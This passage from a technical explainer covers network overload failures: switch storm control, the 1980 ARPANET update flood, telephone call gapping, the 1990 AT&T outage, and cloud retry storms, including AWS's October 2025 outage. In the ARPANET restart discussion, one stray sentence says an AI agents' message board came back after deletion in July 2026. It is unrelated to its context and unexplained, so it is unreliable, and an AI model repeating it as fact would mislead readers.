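Other equipment drops only the excess. A Dell switch manual, *storm-control broadcast*, lists a default threshold of 5% of the link's capacity. On a one-gigabit-per-second link, that still lets through about 74,000 minimum-size frames per second, and every computer that receives them has to process them. This rate limit reduces the storm's effect but leaves the loop in place.

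Alternatively, the switch can shut the port. This ends the storm if the port is part of the loop, but it also cuts off everything behind that port. According to the Cisco manual, the port on one model stays off until an operator turns it back on. This gives someone a chance to find the cause first, since the storm would restart if the port came back on while the loop remained.

Both methods can block legitimate traffic. A computer whose broadcasts don't get through may be unable to find the machines it needs, even though its cable is working. The filter Cisco describes lets spanning tree control messages through but doesn't distinguish ordinary multicasts from the updates that some routers use to find paths. A multicast storm can therefore make the switch block those updates too, disrupting traffic unrelated to the storm.

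Dropping frames can also hide the cause. By default, Cisco's storm control drops excess traffic without sending an alert, so the network may seem merely slow or unreliable while the loop continues. Storm control is off by default on Cisco's and Dell's switches, probably because no single threshold suits every network.

The limit also has to act before the switch is overwhelmed. The network consultancy NetCraftsmen warns in *Understanding Cisco Traffic Storm Control* that on one older switch, software storm control reacted too late, when the processor was already too busy to send spanning tree messages. Hardware limits avoid this by acting as soon as traffic reaches the threshold.

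### The ARPANET failure of 1980

On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the Internet, became unusable for several hours. This time the flood came from the messages that kept the network organised, which the designers had already rate-limited.

Rosen (1981) explains the failure in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*. The network consisted of small computers called IMPs, which passed data to one another. Each IMP sent out updates listing its neighbours and the delay on each line. It had to send at least one update a minute and could send no more than 12. IMPs discarded old updates and forwarded new ones to all their neighbours, so a new update normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second.

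Each update carried a number from 0 to 63 to distinguish new updates from old ones, and after 63 the numbering started again at 0. The update with the larger number counted as newer unless the two numbers differed by more than 32. In that case the numbering had presumably wrapped around, so the smaller number counted as newer.

This works if only a few recent updates exist at once. During the failure, the IMPs held three updates from IMP 50, numbered 8, 40 and 44. By the rule, 40 was newer than 8, because they differ by exactly 32, and 44 was newer than 40. But 8 was newer than 44, because they differ by 36. Each update could therefore replace another forever, and every IMP kept accepting and forwarding them in turn.

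The likely origin was a hardware fault that turned some 1s into 0s. In binary, 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000, so changing one 1 to a 0 turns 44 into 40, and changing another turns 40 into 8. The updates were otherwise identical. A checksum, a value calculated from a packet's contents, protected each update while it travelled. But when an IMP resent an update, it rebuilt the packet from a table in its memory, and the designers had decided that checking that table continuously would take too much computing time. An IMP could therefore send a corrupted number in a packet that looked valid.

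IMP 50 was off the network throughout the outage and generated no updates. The flood consisted of other IMPs forwarding its old ones. Each IMP was limited to 12 new updates a minute, but that limit did not apply to forwarding, so it could not stop the flood.

Processing the updates filled the IMPs' memory and used most of their computing time. They no longer had room to receive the short messages that tested whether their lines worked, so they declared working lines to be down. Rosen points out that the routing program was still calculating correct routes, but it was using resources that everything else needed.

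Operators tried restarting individual IMPs. Each one worked until they reconnected it and its neighbours sent it the bad updates again. Rosen calculated that restarting every IMP at the same time would have solved the problem instantly, because no copy of the updates would have survived to spread. In July 2026, a message board used by a group of AI agents also came back after being deleted.

The engineers instead sent every IMP a patch telling it to ignore updates from IMP 50. This narrow quarantine did no harm because IMP 50 was already down. They worked out the remedy within an hour, but distributing it took several more.

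As a permanent fix, they changed "32 or less" to "less than 32", so 40 no longer counted as newer than 8 and this particular cycle could not form. Other cycles were still possible under the new rule. The numbers 8, 28 and 48 form one, although the same fault would be unlikely to produce those numbers. Rosen acknowledged that the fix could not rule out related problems.

*Reliable broadcast of information in a wide area network* (Lauck, Perlman and Varghese, 1992), a patent, describes a later design without circular numbering. Update numbers only increase, so some update is always the oldest. Updates must still expire after a set age, because a fault could change a number to a very high one, which would make later, genuine updates look old.

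### Hop limits

Expiry by age and expiry by distance both remove a message from the network even if every machine that receives it considers it valid. Packets on the Internet carry a counter that each router reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. Touch and Perlman (2009), in *Transparent Interconnection of Lots of Links (TRILL)*, proposed bringing similar protection to Ethernet. The resulting system wraps each frame in an extra header with a hop count. Manral and Banerjee (2014), in *Transparent Interconnection of Lots of Links (TRILL)*, say that this makes forwarding safe even during temporary loops.

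As with looping mail, a high hop limit gives little protection when messages multiply at each hop. *Exact Hop Count*, a note for Ethernet's standards body, considers giving each packet just enough hops to reach its destination. In a small network with a simple loop, a packet would then visit each switch no more than three times. But a tight limit can cause legitimate packets to expire when a failure forces them onto a longer route.

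### Partitions

A partition limits where a fault can spread, whereas a hop limit restricts how long one message can circulate. Routers partition a network because they don't forward Ethernet broadcasts. As Cisco explains, a spanning tree loop can still form on either side of a routed boundary, but it cannot cross it. If CareGroup had divided its 25,000 ports into 50 equal parts, a loop in one part could have flooded only 500 ports.

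The boundary must also divide the mechanisms that can fail. Touch and Perlman note that the spanning tree protocol covers an entire Ethernet network and cannot be divided into smaller, more stable groups. The ARPANET had a similar weakness because every IMP accepted updates about every other IMP. Internet routing, by contrast, uses separate protocols within and between organisations.

Dividing an existing network usually means reorganising its addresses, and a computer that moves to another part needs a new address. Even then, the protection is incomplete. In a separate guide to finding loops, Cisco warns that a loop can overload the processor of a router attached to the affected part, which may disrupt the router's connections elsewhere.

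### Reaching machines during a flood

In both outages, operators needed the network to repair it. The ARPANET's control centre could normally patch every IMP within minutes, but during the flood this could take three or four hours because most sites had no staff and the only route to them was the congested network. At CareGroup, Kilbridge writes, the diagnostic tools were useless because they worked only from inside the network. The modems that Cisco's team found were very slow, but they used telephone lines, which the storm couldn't affect. Halamka recalls that ordinary telephones and voicemail also let managers keep in touch with staff after email and web-based paging failed.

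A separate line doesn't help much if the machine at the other end is too busy to respond. ARPANET operators could telephone some of the IMPs and learned that the machines were running but had lost their connections. The calls did not free the memory and computing time that the updates were using. Rosen therefore proposed an alarm that would detect when an important program used too many resources and automatically put the IMP into a basic maintenance state, where it would stop carrying data but operators could still control and restart it remotely. If every IMP had done this, operators could have restarted the whole network much sooner.

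Rosen's proposal depended on the alarm not going off by mistake, which had already been a problem with a safety check on the IMPs. Their hardware could detect some memory errors, including single lost bits like those that had corrupted the numbers. Engineers had turned the check off because most of its alarms were false, and each one halted the machine until somebody restarted it in person.

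## Telephone overload controls: call gapping and the AT&amp;T failure of 1990

During the ARPANET failure, routing updates used up computing time that the machines needed for other work. Telephone exchanges, the machines that connect calls, can also run out of computing time when too many people dial at once. Phone companies could not stop people from dialling, so their engineers looked for ways to refuse calls early, using little computing time.

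### Why more attempts can mean fewer calls

Radio phone-ins, television votes, disasters and equipment failures can cause sudden surges in calls. NICC's *ISUP Overload Controls* (2001), a study by a British industry committee on links between phone networks, includes several months of records for one type of call on one operator's network. Surges often reached four or five times the normal daily peak, and the largest was about 3,300 calls a second across the network. Individual exchanges could handle between 20 and 1,000 calls a second. Building enough capacity for these peaks would be expensive and wouldn't help most callers, because the lines they are trying to reach are already busy.

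An exchange does much of its work before anyone knows whether a call will succeed. It gives the caller a dial tone, collects the digits, checks the number and searches for a route. Boel and van Schuppen, in *Overload control for switches of communication systems*, modelled what happens when these steps slow down. More callers hang up partway, which wastes the work already done, and many of them dial again. Beyond a certain point, the exchange connects fewer calls as attempts increase.

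Refusing a call takes computing time too. NICC describes an exchange with two numbers: *C*, the most calls it can complete in a second, and *M*, the rate of attempts at which it completes none. If completed calls fall in a straight line between those points, an exchange that receives *x* attempts a second completes

*C*(*M* − *x*)/(*M* − *C*)

calls a second. In one of NICC's examples, *C* is 100 and *M* is 500. At 300 attempts a second the exchange completes 50 calls, and at 400 it completes 25. Beyond 500 its internal queues may overflow, and it may have to restart. The decline in a real exchange may not be a straight line.

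Redialling makes this much worse. Suppose 80% of refused callers try again. Once the example exchange is past its capacity, each additional attempt adds 1.25 refusals on average, because the exchange refuses that attempt and also completes a quarter of a call fewer. Since 80% of those refusals lead to another attempt, R is 0.8 × 1.25, or 1. If 110 new callers a second then try to get through, 10% more than the exchange can handle, attempts climb to 550 a second and nobody gets through. If half of the refused callers redial instead, the same demand settles at about 127 attempts a second, and 93 calls succeed. NICC reports that callers in some events made up to ten attempts for each call they wanted to make.

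### One busy number or a busy network

A surge of calls to a single number, such as a concert ticket line, is a focused overload. After an earthquake, people call many different numbers, and the overload is general. In *Re: Rock Concert Stars Jam Local Phone Service*, a post to an online telephone forum, AT&T engineer Varney (1992) explained why the two need different treatment.

In a focused overload, the ticket calls may fill the direct circuits between two exchanges while the rest of the network has room. Routing other calls through a third exchange can then help them get through, but rerouting the ticket calls is pointless because the ticket line is busy whichever route they take.

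In a general overload, the third exchange is also short of capacity. A call routed through it takes two circuits instead of one, so it may displace two direct calls, and it adds to another exchange's work. If the person being called is unreachable, those circuits and that work are wasted. Varney notes that the two kinds of overload cannot be distinguished from a single exchange, so each exchange has to respond as if the overload were the more severe, general kind. Staff who can see the whole network work out the real cause and tell the exchanges what to do.

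*Traffic Congestion Patterns* (Hanmer and Wu, 1999) distinguishes expansive controls, which open extra routes, from protective controls, which turn work away. CCITT's *Network Management Controls*, an international recommendation for telephone companies, includes both. Operators can open temporary routes or cancel existing alternative routes. They can also apply heavier limits to destinations where few calls are answered, which leaves circuits free for calls more likely to succeed. After a disaster, they can reserve some two-way circuits for outgoing calls, so that relatives phoning in don't prevent people in the area from phoning out.

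### Percent blocking and call gapping

The simplest way to turn calls away is percent blocking, in which an exchange refuses each call with a fixed probability. At a setting of 90%, it admits 10 calls a second when 100 arrive, but 100 a second when 1,000 arrive, because the setting controls the proportion of calls admitted and not their number.

With call gapping, an exchange that admits a call to a restricted number refuses all others for *g* seconds, then admits the next one to arrive. This resembles a token bucket that holds one token, except that tokens arrive on a fixed schedule, while each gap starts when the exchange admits a call. If each of *N* exchanges uses a gap of *g* seconds, together they admit at most *N*/*g* calls a second over time, however many people dial. With 100 exchanges and 10-second gaps, the limit is 10 calls a second.

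However, the limit depends on the number of exchanges. The table assumes that the destination can accept 10 calls a second and that calls arrive at random, spread evenly across the exchanges.

| Demand | Exchanges | Admitted with 90% blocking | Admitted with 10-second gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 calls a second | 100 | 10 a second | 9.1 a second |
| 1,000 calls a second | 100 | 100 a second | 9.9 a second |
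| 100 calls a second | 5 | 10 a second | 0.5 a second |

Call gapping protects the destination when demand grows tenfold. But when all the callers are in one region with only five exchanges, the same gap leaves 95% of the destination's capacity unused.

*Comparison of call gapping and percent blocking for overload control* (Berger, AT&T Bell Laboratories, 1991) compares the two methods on nine criteria, seven of them about how well a fixed setting copes when conditions change. Call gapping coped better with changes in total demand and delivered more useful work overall. It kept the rate of useful work reasonable in conditions where percent blocking let it fall to zero. Percent blocking did better when the number of active sources changed or when some sources sent far more calls than others. The best blocking percentage depends only on total demand, so operators can set it without knowing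 where the calls come from.

Berger (1991) found in a companion paper, *Overload control using rate control throttle*, that a token bucket of any size copes with changes in demand significantly better than either method. With call gapping, an exchange loses time between the end of a gap and the next call, which is why the first row of the table shows 9.1 calls a second instead of 10. A token bucket loses less because tokens keep arriving while the exchange waits for a call, and a larger bucket can save more of them. If the bucket holds at least ten tokens and calls arrive at random, operators can usually set the refill rate without knowing the demand. The advantage shrinks when calls arrive in bursts. As with call gapping, the combined limit grows with the number of exchanges.

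Telephone engineers also use a leaky bucket, which works like a token bucket in reverse. Each call adds to a bucket that drains at a steady rate, and the exchange refuses calls when the bucket is full.

### Automatic code gapping

In the American telephone network, a central database translated freephone numbers, those beginning with 800, into ordinary ones, so every freephone call started with a query from an exchange to the database. When the database received too many queries, it could use automatic code gapping, which meant sending the exchanges an instruction to apply call gapping to a block of numbers. The instruction specified the length of the gap and how long the gapping should last.

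*Service control point congestion control method*, a Bellcore patent by Atai, describes an incident in which the method failed. A widely advertised event in one area prompted a flood of calls to a single freephone number with only a few operators. The link from that area to the database could carry about 280 queries a second, while the database could answer about 450. The link filled up first, so the database never reached the load that would have triggered call gapping. The link's own protection discarded messages regardless of the number dialled, so callers to other freephone numbers lost their calls too.

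In Atai's solution, the database requests reports from exchanges on the outcome of, say, 1% of calls. For each number, it estimates how many people are calling and what share of them hear a busy signal or lose the call. If both figures are high, it imposes a gap on calls to that number only, and lengthens the gap if the next set of reports is no better.

Small samples take time to collect. At 200 queries a second, a 1% sample yields 60 reports in 30 seconds. NICC found that most surges peak in about a minute, so a control that needs several 30-second steps to find the right gap could find it only after the peak. A shorter interval or a larger sample would make the control faster, but shorter intervals give less reliable estimates and larger samples create more messages.

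### Refusing calls where they start

In all these methods, the best place to refuse a call is usually the exchange nearest the caller. Whitehead and Williams (2002) explain why in *Adaptive Network Overload Controls*, drawing on their work at BT, the British telephone company. An exchange can protect itself by refusing calls, but each refusal takes some work, such as checking whether the call has priority. If attempts keep rising, the exchange will eventually spend all its time refusing calls. Refusing a call early also frees the circuits and links along the way, including links like the one that filled up in Atai's example.

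Call gapping puts extra load on the exchange where the calls start. Varney saw the figures for a Garth Brooks ticket sale in which almost every exchange had applied call gapping to the ticket number. The exchange serving the ticket line still received about twice as many calls as it was built to handle in its busiest hour. Refused callers learned at once that the call had failed, so they hung up, waited for a dial tone and pressed redial.

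An exchange can give only a limited number of people a dial tone at once, because each caller needs a device that receives the dialled digits. In Varney's example, an exchange with 60,000 lines handles 50 outgoing calls a second, so it needs 300 of these devices if dialling takes six seconds. Fewer than 1,000 people who keep redialling a ticket line, under 2% of the exchange's customers, can occupy all of them. Everyone else then waits for a dial tone, including people who need an ambulance.

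A colleague of Varney's recommended playing refused callers a very quiet recording with some clicks in the background, so they would think the call was still going through. This deceives the caller, but it lowers the redial rate without blocking anyone else. Phone companies could also give radio stations that often held phone-ins their own small group of circuits, known as a choke network, so that the stations' callers could not fill the circuits everyone else used.

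Emergency calls also had separate circuits in many areas, but these helped only after the caller had dialled, because an exchange can't identify a 911 call until it has collected the digits. Some exchanges therefore gave certain lines faster access to a dial tone, usually those of hospitals, doctors and the police. An ordinary household calling an ambulance did not get this priority. CCITT's recommendation also allows exchanges to exempt priority calls from automatic limits.

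### Why fixed settings failed

Whitehead and Williams found it very difficult to choose the right gap in advance, even for announced events such as television votes. An overloaded exchange could be receiving calls from fewer than ten other exchanges or from around 100, and a central database could be receiving them from several hundred. Many surges also came without warning. Whitehead and Williams concluded that controls have to be part of the network equipment, act quickly without human help and adapt to the load.

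Hanmer and Wu, who worked at the equipment maker Lucent, similarly thought that human operators look away, miss things and often overreact. They still recommend letting people override the automatic controls.

The international standard for messages between exchanges included a procedure called automatic congestion control, but it did not specify in enough detail how exchanges should reduce their traffic. An overloaded exchange added a congestion level, 1 or 2, to the messages it sent when calls ended. Its neighbours then reduced their traffic for a set time, with a suggested value of five seconds. NICC surveyed nine suppliers and received complete replies from four. At least one had implemented no restriction, yet could still claim to comply under a literal reading of the standard.

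Siemens simulated a common version of the procedure and found that the overloaded exchange swung between too many calls and too few. Its neighbours all received the warning at about the same time, so they restricted and later released traffic together. NICC calls this the "Barn Door" effect. At 5.7 times the normal load, it halved the number of successful calls. Longer and shorter timers didn't help, and no single pair of blocking percentages worked in every situation. Lucent found the same effect when it used leaky buckets instead of percentages.

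NICC's alternative uses the rate of refusals as feedback. Each source exchange has a small target for how many of its calls the overloaded exchange refuses per second. The source restricts more calls when refusals exceed the target and fewer when they fall below it. It needs no information about the overloaded exchange's capacity or how many other exchanges are sending calls.

If ten sources each have a target of 0.5 refusals a second, the formula above gives 104 attempts and 99 completed calls a second for the exchange with a capacity of 100 calls a second. With 100 such sources, it gives 140 attempts and 90 completed calls. The targets therefore need to add up to a small fraction of the capacity. Equal targets also give every source an equal share of that capacity.

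The control also needs rules for starting and stopping. NICC recommends beginning with a severe restriction, because a surge can overwhelm an exchange before a gradual response takes effect. A leaky bucket can count refusals so that a brief, harmless burst doesn't trigger the restriction. When the surge subsides, a timer keeps the control ready for a while in case calls surge again. NICC proved that a control of this kind settles at a single stable load. The proof ignores message delays and random variation in demand, so NICC still advised operators to test their equipment at realistic loads.

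For connections to networks with no adequate control, NICC suggested limiting the number of circuits. A failed call lasts about a second, so 270 circuits can deliver at most about 270 failing calls a second. The committee recommended this number for an exchange with a capacity of 150 and a breaking point of 1,500. If 10% of calls succeeded and lasted two minutes, the operator could allow almost 3,500 circuits for the same rate of attempts. But any concurrency cap allows a higher rate when calls are shorter, so if every call then started to fail, those circuits could deliver nearly 3,500 attempts a second.

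### Telling each source how much to send

Internet telephone systems use a protocol called SIP to set up calls. An overloaded SIP server may answer with the error code 503, "Service Unavailable". *Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Overload Control* (Gurbani, Hilt and Schulzrinne, 2014) explains that this response may make the overload worse, because traffic can swing from one server to another.

Under their standard, an overloaded server adds a percentage to its replies to each sender, and the sender holds back that share of its requests. The restriction ends after half a second, or another period set by the server, unless a new instruction has arrived. Each instruction carries a sequence number so that a delayed reply can't replace a newer one. Instructions apply only between neighbouring machines, so a sender that has to cut its traffic may need to send its own instructions to the machines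 that send to it.

This is percent blocking with frequent updates. If demand doubles between instructions, so does the traffic that gets through, although the server can correct this half a second later. *Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Rate Control* (Noel and Williams, 2015) added a version in which the server gives each sender a maximum number of requests per second. Traffic then stays within the limit even if demand suddenly rises, but the server has to divide its capacity among the senders.

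The sender and server must agree on which version they are using, because a value of 0 means "hold nothing back" in the percentage version and "send nothing" in the rate version.

### The AT&T failure of 15 January 1990

AT&T's long-distance exchanges already signalled neighbouring exchanges when to stop sending calls. On 15 January 1990, a fault in how the exchanges handled the return to normal disrupted the network for nine hours.

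According to AT&T's official report, which Kemp (1990) posted online as *AT&T Crash Statement*, an exchange in New York had a minor hardware problem at about 2:30 p.m. The exchange stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, which was routine, and notified its neighbours, which marked it as out of service. After recovering, it began sending them calls again.

*Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) quotes an interview in which Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, described a software change made the previous month. Before the change, a recovering exchange announced its return, and its neighbours checked. To speed things up, AT&T made neighbours treat the first new call from an exchange as the sign that it was back. On receiving that call, a neighbour spent several seconds updating its records. If two calls from New York arrived within a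 hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they corrupted some of the neighbour's data.

*All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995) traces the fault to one misplaced "break" instruction. When a second call arrived too soon after the first, the program jumped past the code that should have handled it and overwrote data it still needed. The exchange detected the damage and took the affected processor out of service to reset it. A duplicate processor took over, but it ran the same software, so another pair of closely spaced calls could shut it down too. When that happened, the exchange was cut off from the network that carried call messages.

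When that exchange recovered, it began sending calls to its neighbours, some of which failed in the same way. All 114 exchanges had the faulty software, so each recovery could cause new failures, including in exchanges that had already recovered. This differed from the ARPANET failure, in which neighbours passed the bad updates back to each machine that restarted.

AT&T's usual repairs didn't work. Its engineers stabilised the network by suspending message traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the affected processors. The last link was clear at 11:30 p.m. Burke attributes the recovery to the lower load late in the evening, which would also have reduced the number of messages. On Tuesday AT&T went back to the previous software, and its engineers later reproduced the fault in a laboratory.

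The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the failure cut AT&T's capacity by half. Burke writes that almost 50% of calls failed and that the company blocked more than 50 million calls and lost more than $60 million. BTW Media compared several accounts and found no audited total for either calls or money. The 50 million looks high if it counts separate calls. Burke writes that AT&T normally carried about 115 million calls a day. Even if two-thirds of those had fallen within the nine-hour failure, half of them would be about 38 million. Repeated attempts by the same callers could explain the difference.

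Limiting callers would not have fixed the fault. The failure happened on a public holiday, and AT&T noted that there were fewer calls than on a normal Monday, so a limit high enough to allow ordinary traffic would never have taken effect.

A much lower limit could have made failures rarer. If calls arrive independently, the number of closely spaced pairs grows with the square of the call rate. Suppose a recovering exchange sends a neighbour ten calls a second, and the neighbour needs five seconds to update its records. About five pairs of calls would arrive within a hundredth of a second of each other. Halving the call rate would still leave an average of 1.25 pairs at each neighbour, and the recovering exchange had many neighbours. A limit of one call a second would reduce the average to 0.05, but it would also block 90% of the calls.

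The fault would also have remained in every exchange, where the next routine recovery could have triggered it again. AT&T could have limited the spread of the failure by first installing the update on only some exchanges, since those with the old software would have kept working. But a short trial might not have revealed the fault. The new software had been running in all 114 exchanges for about a month, including the busy Christmas season, before the New York exchange set off the chain of failures.

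## Retry storms in cloud services

When a program gets no answer from a cloud service, it usually sends the request again. This often works, because a request that fails on one of the service's machines may succeed on another a moment later. But if the request failed because the service was overloaded, the retry adds to the overload. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, calls retries "selfish" because each one takes up more of the server's time to improve one client's chance of success.

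### How retries multiply

Most web applications have several layers, and retries multiply when each layer makes its own. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, describes code in the user's browser that calls a frontend server, which calls a backend server, which calls a database. Each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. If the database fails every request, the backend tries four times before reporting an error. The frontend can call the backend four times, which brings the total to 16 database requests. The browser can call the frontend four times, so one click can send the database 4³, or 64, requests. In Amazon's example, five layers make three tries each, for a total of 3⁵, or 243.

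These are worst cases. If attempts at the database fail independently, each click causes an average of two attempts when half fail, about ten when 90% fail and 64 when all fail. Retries therefore add the most load when the database is already failing and can't handle it.

Even one layer of retries can turn a slight overload into a large one. In another of Google's examples, a backend can handle 10,000 requests a second and rejects the rest, while a frontend sends 10,100, or 1% too many. A second later the frontend resends the 100 rejected requests along with 10,100 new ones, so the backend rejects 200, then 300, and so on. The growth eventually stops because the frontend gives up on a request after ten attempts. But if the backend rejects requests at random, the load levels off only at about 27,000 a second, nearly triple the original traffic. If rejecting requests took no computing time,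 99% of the original requests would still succeed in the end. In practice it takes some, as it did in telephone exchanges, so the backend completes fewer requests and may crash.

### Metastable failures

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that a feedback loop sustains after the trigger, such as a surge in traffic, has gone. In a retry storm, overload makes requests time out, the timeouts cause retries, and the retries maintain the overload. The system stays busy but completes very little useful work.

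Their framework has three states. A stable system has so little load that it recovers from any temporary overload without help. A vulnerable system also runs normally, but a large enough trigger can push it into the third state, metastable failure. Charapko (2024), one of the paper's co-authors, describes an example service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. After a surge, retries keep the total above 1,000 even though demand has returned to 750. The service recovers only if demand drops below 500.

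*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calculates the safe level of demand by dividing the system's capacity by the greatest amplification the feedback loop can cause. Charapko's figures imply an amplification of two. If clients could retry each request twice, the amplification could reach three, and the same service would be certain to recover only below 333 requests a second. If clients could retry without limit, no level of demand would be safe.

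Few companies would pay for three times the machines they normally need, so most systems run in the vulnerable state. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, which stores copies of recent answers and handles 90% of requests, so the service can now accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, so the load stays on the database. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable.

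*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated retry storm in which a server could handle 35 requests per step and clients sent 30. Clients retried each unanswered request every four steps, with no limit on retries. The server had room for only five extra requests per step, and retries of 20 overdue requests were enough to fill it. The system recovered after a short surge, but after a longer one the backlog kept growing even though demand had returned to 30. Much of the server's work by then was answering retries of requests it had already served.

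In this simulation, longer waits between retries were enough to prevent the failure without reducing demand. The researchers preferred to have the server handle first attempts before retries, which avoids the extra delay. They also argue that defining this kind of failure as overload is too narrow, because two parts of a system can keep disturbing each other in other ways. At a large gaming company, for example, the number of active servers kept swinging up and down.

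Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew about such problems. Telephone engineers who had studied redialling also knew about them.

### How often this happens

Bronson and colleagues used simplified versions of failures at Facebook. To see whether other companies had similar failures, Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports, looking for a temporary trigger, a feedback loop and repairs that typically end such loops. They found 21 metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. They added one from Twitter, where some of them worked, bringing the total to 22 at 11 organisations. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade were on the list.

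Retries sustained 11 of the 21 public incidents. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and load spikes occurred in about 35% of the incidents. Many incidents had more than one trigger. Engineers reduced the load directly in over half of the incidents. The longest incident lasted more than three days.

Many reports left out details, so the researchers had to use their own judgement, and they marked several cases as only plausible. One of the 21, a failure in a Cassandra database, doesn't fit their definition because the database was running at 10% to 30% of capacity and recovered by itself once the trigger was gone. Companies also tend to publish reports on their worst outages, so the survey is better evidence that metastable failures can be severe than of how common they are.

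### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region cut off access to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault was in the software that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the Internet's directory of addresses. A program called the Planner regularly lists the machines that should receive traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, enter these lists into the directory.

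One Enactor was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor installed a much newer plan there. The late Enactor overwrote that plan with its old one. The second Enactor then ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one now in use. This left the main address with no machines listed under it at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and no Enactor could install a new plan. Engineers had to restore the directory themselves, and finished by 2:25 a.m.

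Virtual machines already running on EC2 kept working, but customers still could not start new ones. EC2's management software keeps a lease on each physical server, which it renews by checking the server every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since the fault began. EC2 does not start virtual machines on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew leases across the region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and the software queued more, which AWS describes as "congestive collapse".

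AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this failure. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other repairs, engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that managed the leases. The restarts cleared the queue, whereas restarting the mail program in the Bedlam storm had brought the same queue back. The software then had time to complete each renewal, and by 5:28 a.m. it held leases on all the servers.

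A second backlog had built up in the system that sends network settings to virtual machines, so some new machines started without working connections. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, tested these machines before their settings arrived. The tests alternately failed and passed, so healthy capacity kept going in and out of service. This overloaded the testing system, and more capacity was removed automatically as a result. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors.

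Even after the leases were back, the throttling caused "request limit exceeded" errors for many customers when they tried to start machines. Engineers began relaxing the limits at 11:23 a.m., and EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m. The DNS fault had lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, and EC2 took another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover.

AWS is changing the throttle on the network settings system so that it admits less work as the queue grows. AWS is also putting a rate limit on a safety measure by limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

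### Backoff and jitter

The simplest protection against multiplying retries is to retry at only one layer. Google also advises clients not to retry permanent errors, such as a malformed request, which will fail every time. A request may also have succeeded even though the response was lost, and retrying it could create a second virtual machine or a second payment. Amazon therefore considers retrying an action with side effects safe only if the service makes repeats harmless, a property called idempotency. EC2, for example, lets a client attach an identifier to a launch request so that the service can recognise a repeat.

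Retries that remain should be spread out. Under exponential backoff, the maximum wait doubles after each failure, and a random element, called jitter, keeps clients from all retrying at once. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula in its client libraries, the code that customers' programs use to call AWS:

delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 seconds, base × 2ⁿ)

Here *n* is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The base is 50 milliseconds for errors that are usually brief and one second when the service rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit. If 1,000 clients get a brief error at the same moment, their first retries are spread over 50 milliseconds.

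Backoff delays retries but may not reduce their number. If an outage continues and clients try every request three times, traffic eventually triples, however long they wait between attempts. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, backoff worked because clients retried forever, so longer waits meant fewer retries per step.

### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits total retries across many requests. Google suggests, for example, allowing a running program at most 60 retries a minute and not retrying failed requests once it reaches that limit.

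AWS's client libraries limit retries with a token bucket that starts with 500 tokens and refills when requests succeed. A retry uses 14 tokens after a brief error, or 5 after the service rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit, and the client gets those tokens back if the retry succeeds. Each request that succeeds the first time adds one token, up to the maximum. When the tokens run out, the client stops retrying but still makes first attempts. In a complete outage, each client can make 35 retries at 14 tokens each before it has too few tokens for another.

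AWS increased the tokens deducted for each ordinary retry from 5 to 14 so that clients would stop retrying sooner in a long outage. Several of its older libraries had no standard retry budget by default. AWS made the new rules the default on 10 November 2026, though availability varies by library.

AWS says that the budget starts to drain when more than about 22% of requests fail in this way. That figure is right if each attempt has an independent 22% chance of failing. But if one part of the service is broken and the same requests fail on all three attempts, each failed request uses 28 tokens and each success restores one, so the budget drains once about 3.4% of requests fail. A small broken part can therefore use up the retries for the client's other requests.

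Each client also has its own retry budget, so a thousand clients can make 35,000 retries before they all run out. A client can at least detect overload quickly by counting retries over a short period. *RetryGuard* (2025) calculates that the retry rate rises very steeply when demand passes capacity, which makes this count a reliable test.

### Load shedding

Servers can't rely on every client to behave well, so they also need to reject some requests, which engineers call load shedding. A server might reject new requests whenever it already has a certain number in progress. Google warns that an ordinary rate limit may not stop a failure that has already begun, because the limit often isn't based on the server's current condition. For example, a limit of 10,000 requests a second won't protect a server that can currently handle only 1,000.

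A server can also discard requests whose clients have stopped waiting. If a client gives up after 10 seconds and its request spends 11 seconds in a queue, any work on that request is wasted, and the client may already have sent another. If each request carries its deadline from layer to layer, every server can check whether there is still time to answer. Some servers handle the newest requests first because their clients are more likely to still be waiting.

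Once an overloaded service starts failing, operators may have to cut its load far below the level that triggered the failure. In Google's example, a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 doesn't help, because only some of the servers are working at any moment and each one that restarts is immediately overwhelmed. If 10% are healthy, the load has to drop to about 1,000. Operators can then raise it gradually as servers return.

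Operators can choose which work to refuse. During the October outage, AWS throttled background jobs on Lambda, its service for running short programs, to leave capacity for requests that someone was waiting on.

### Circuit breakers

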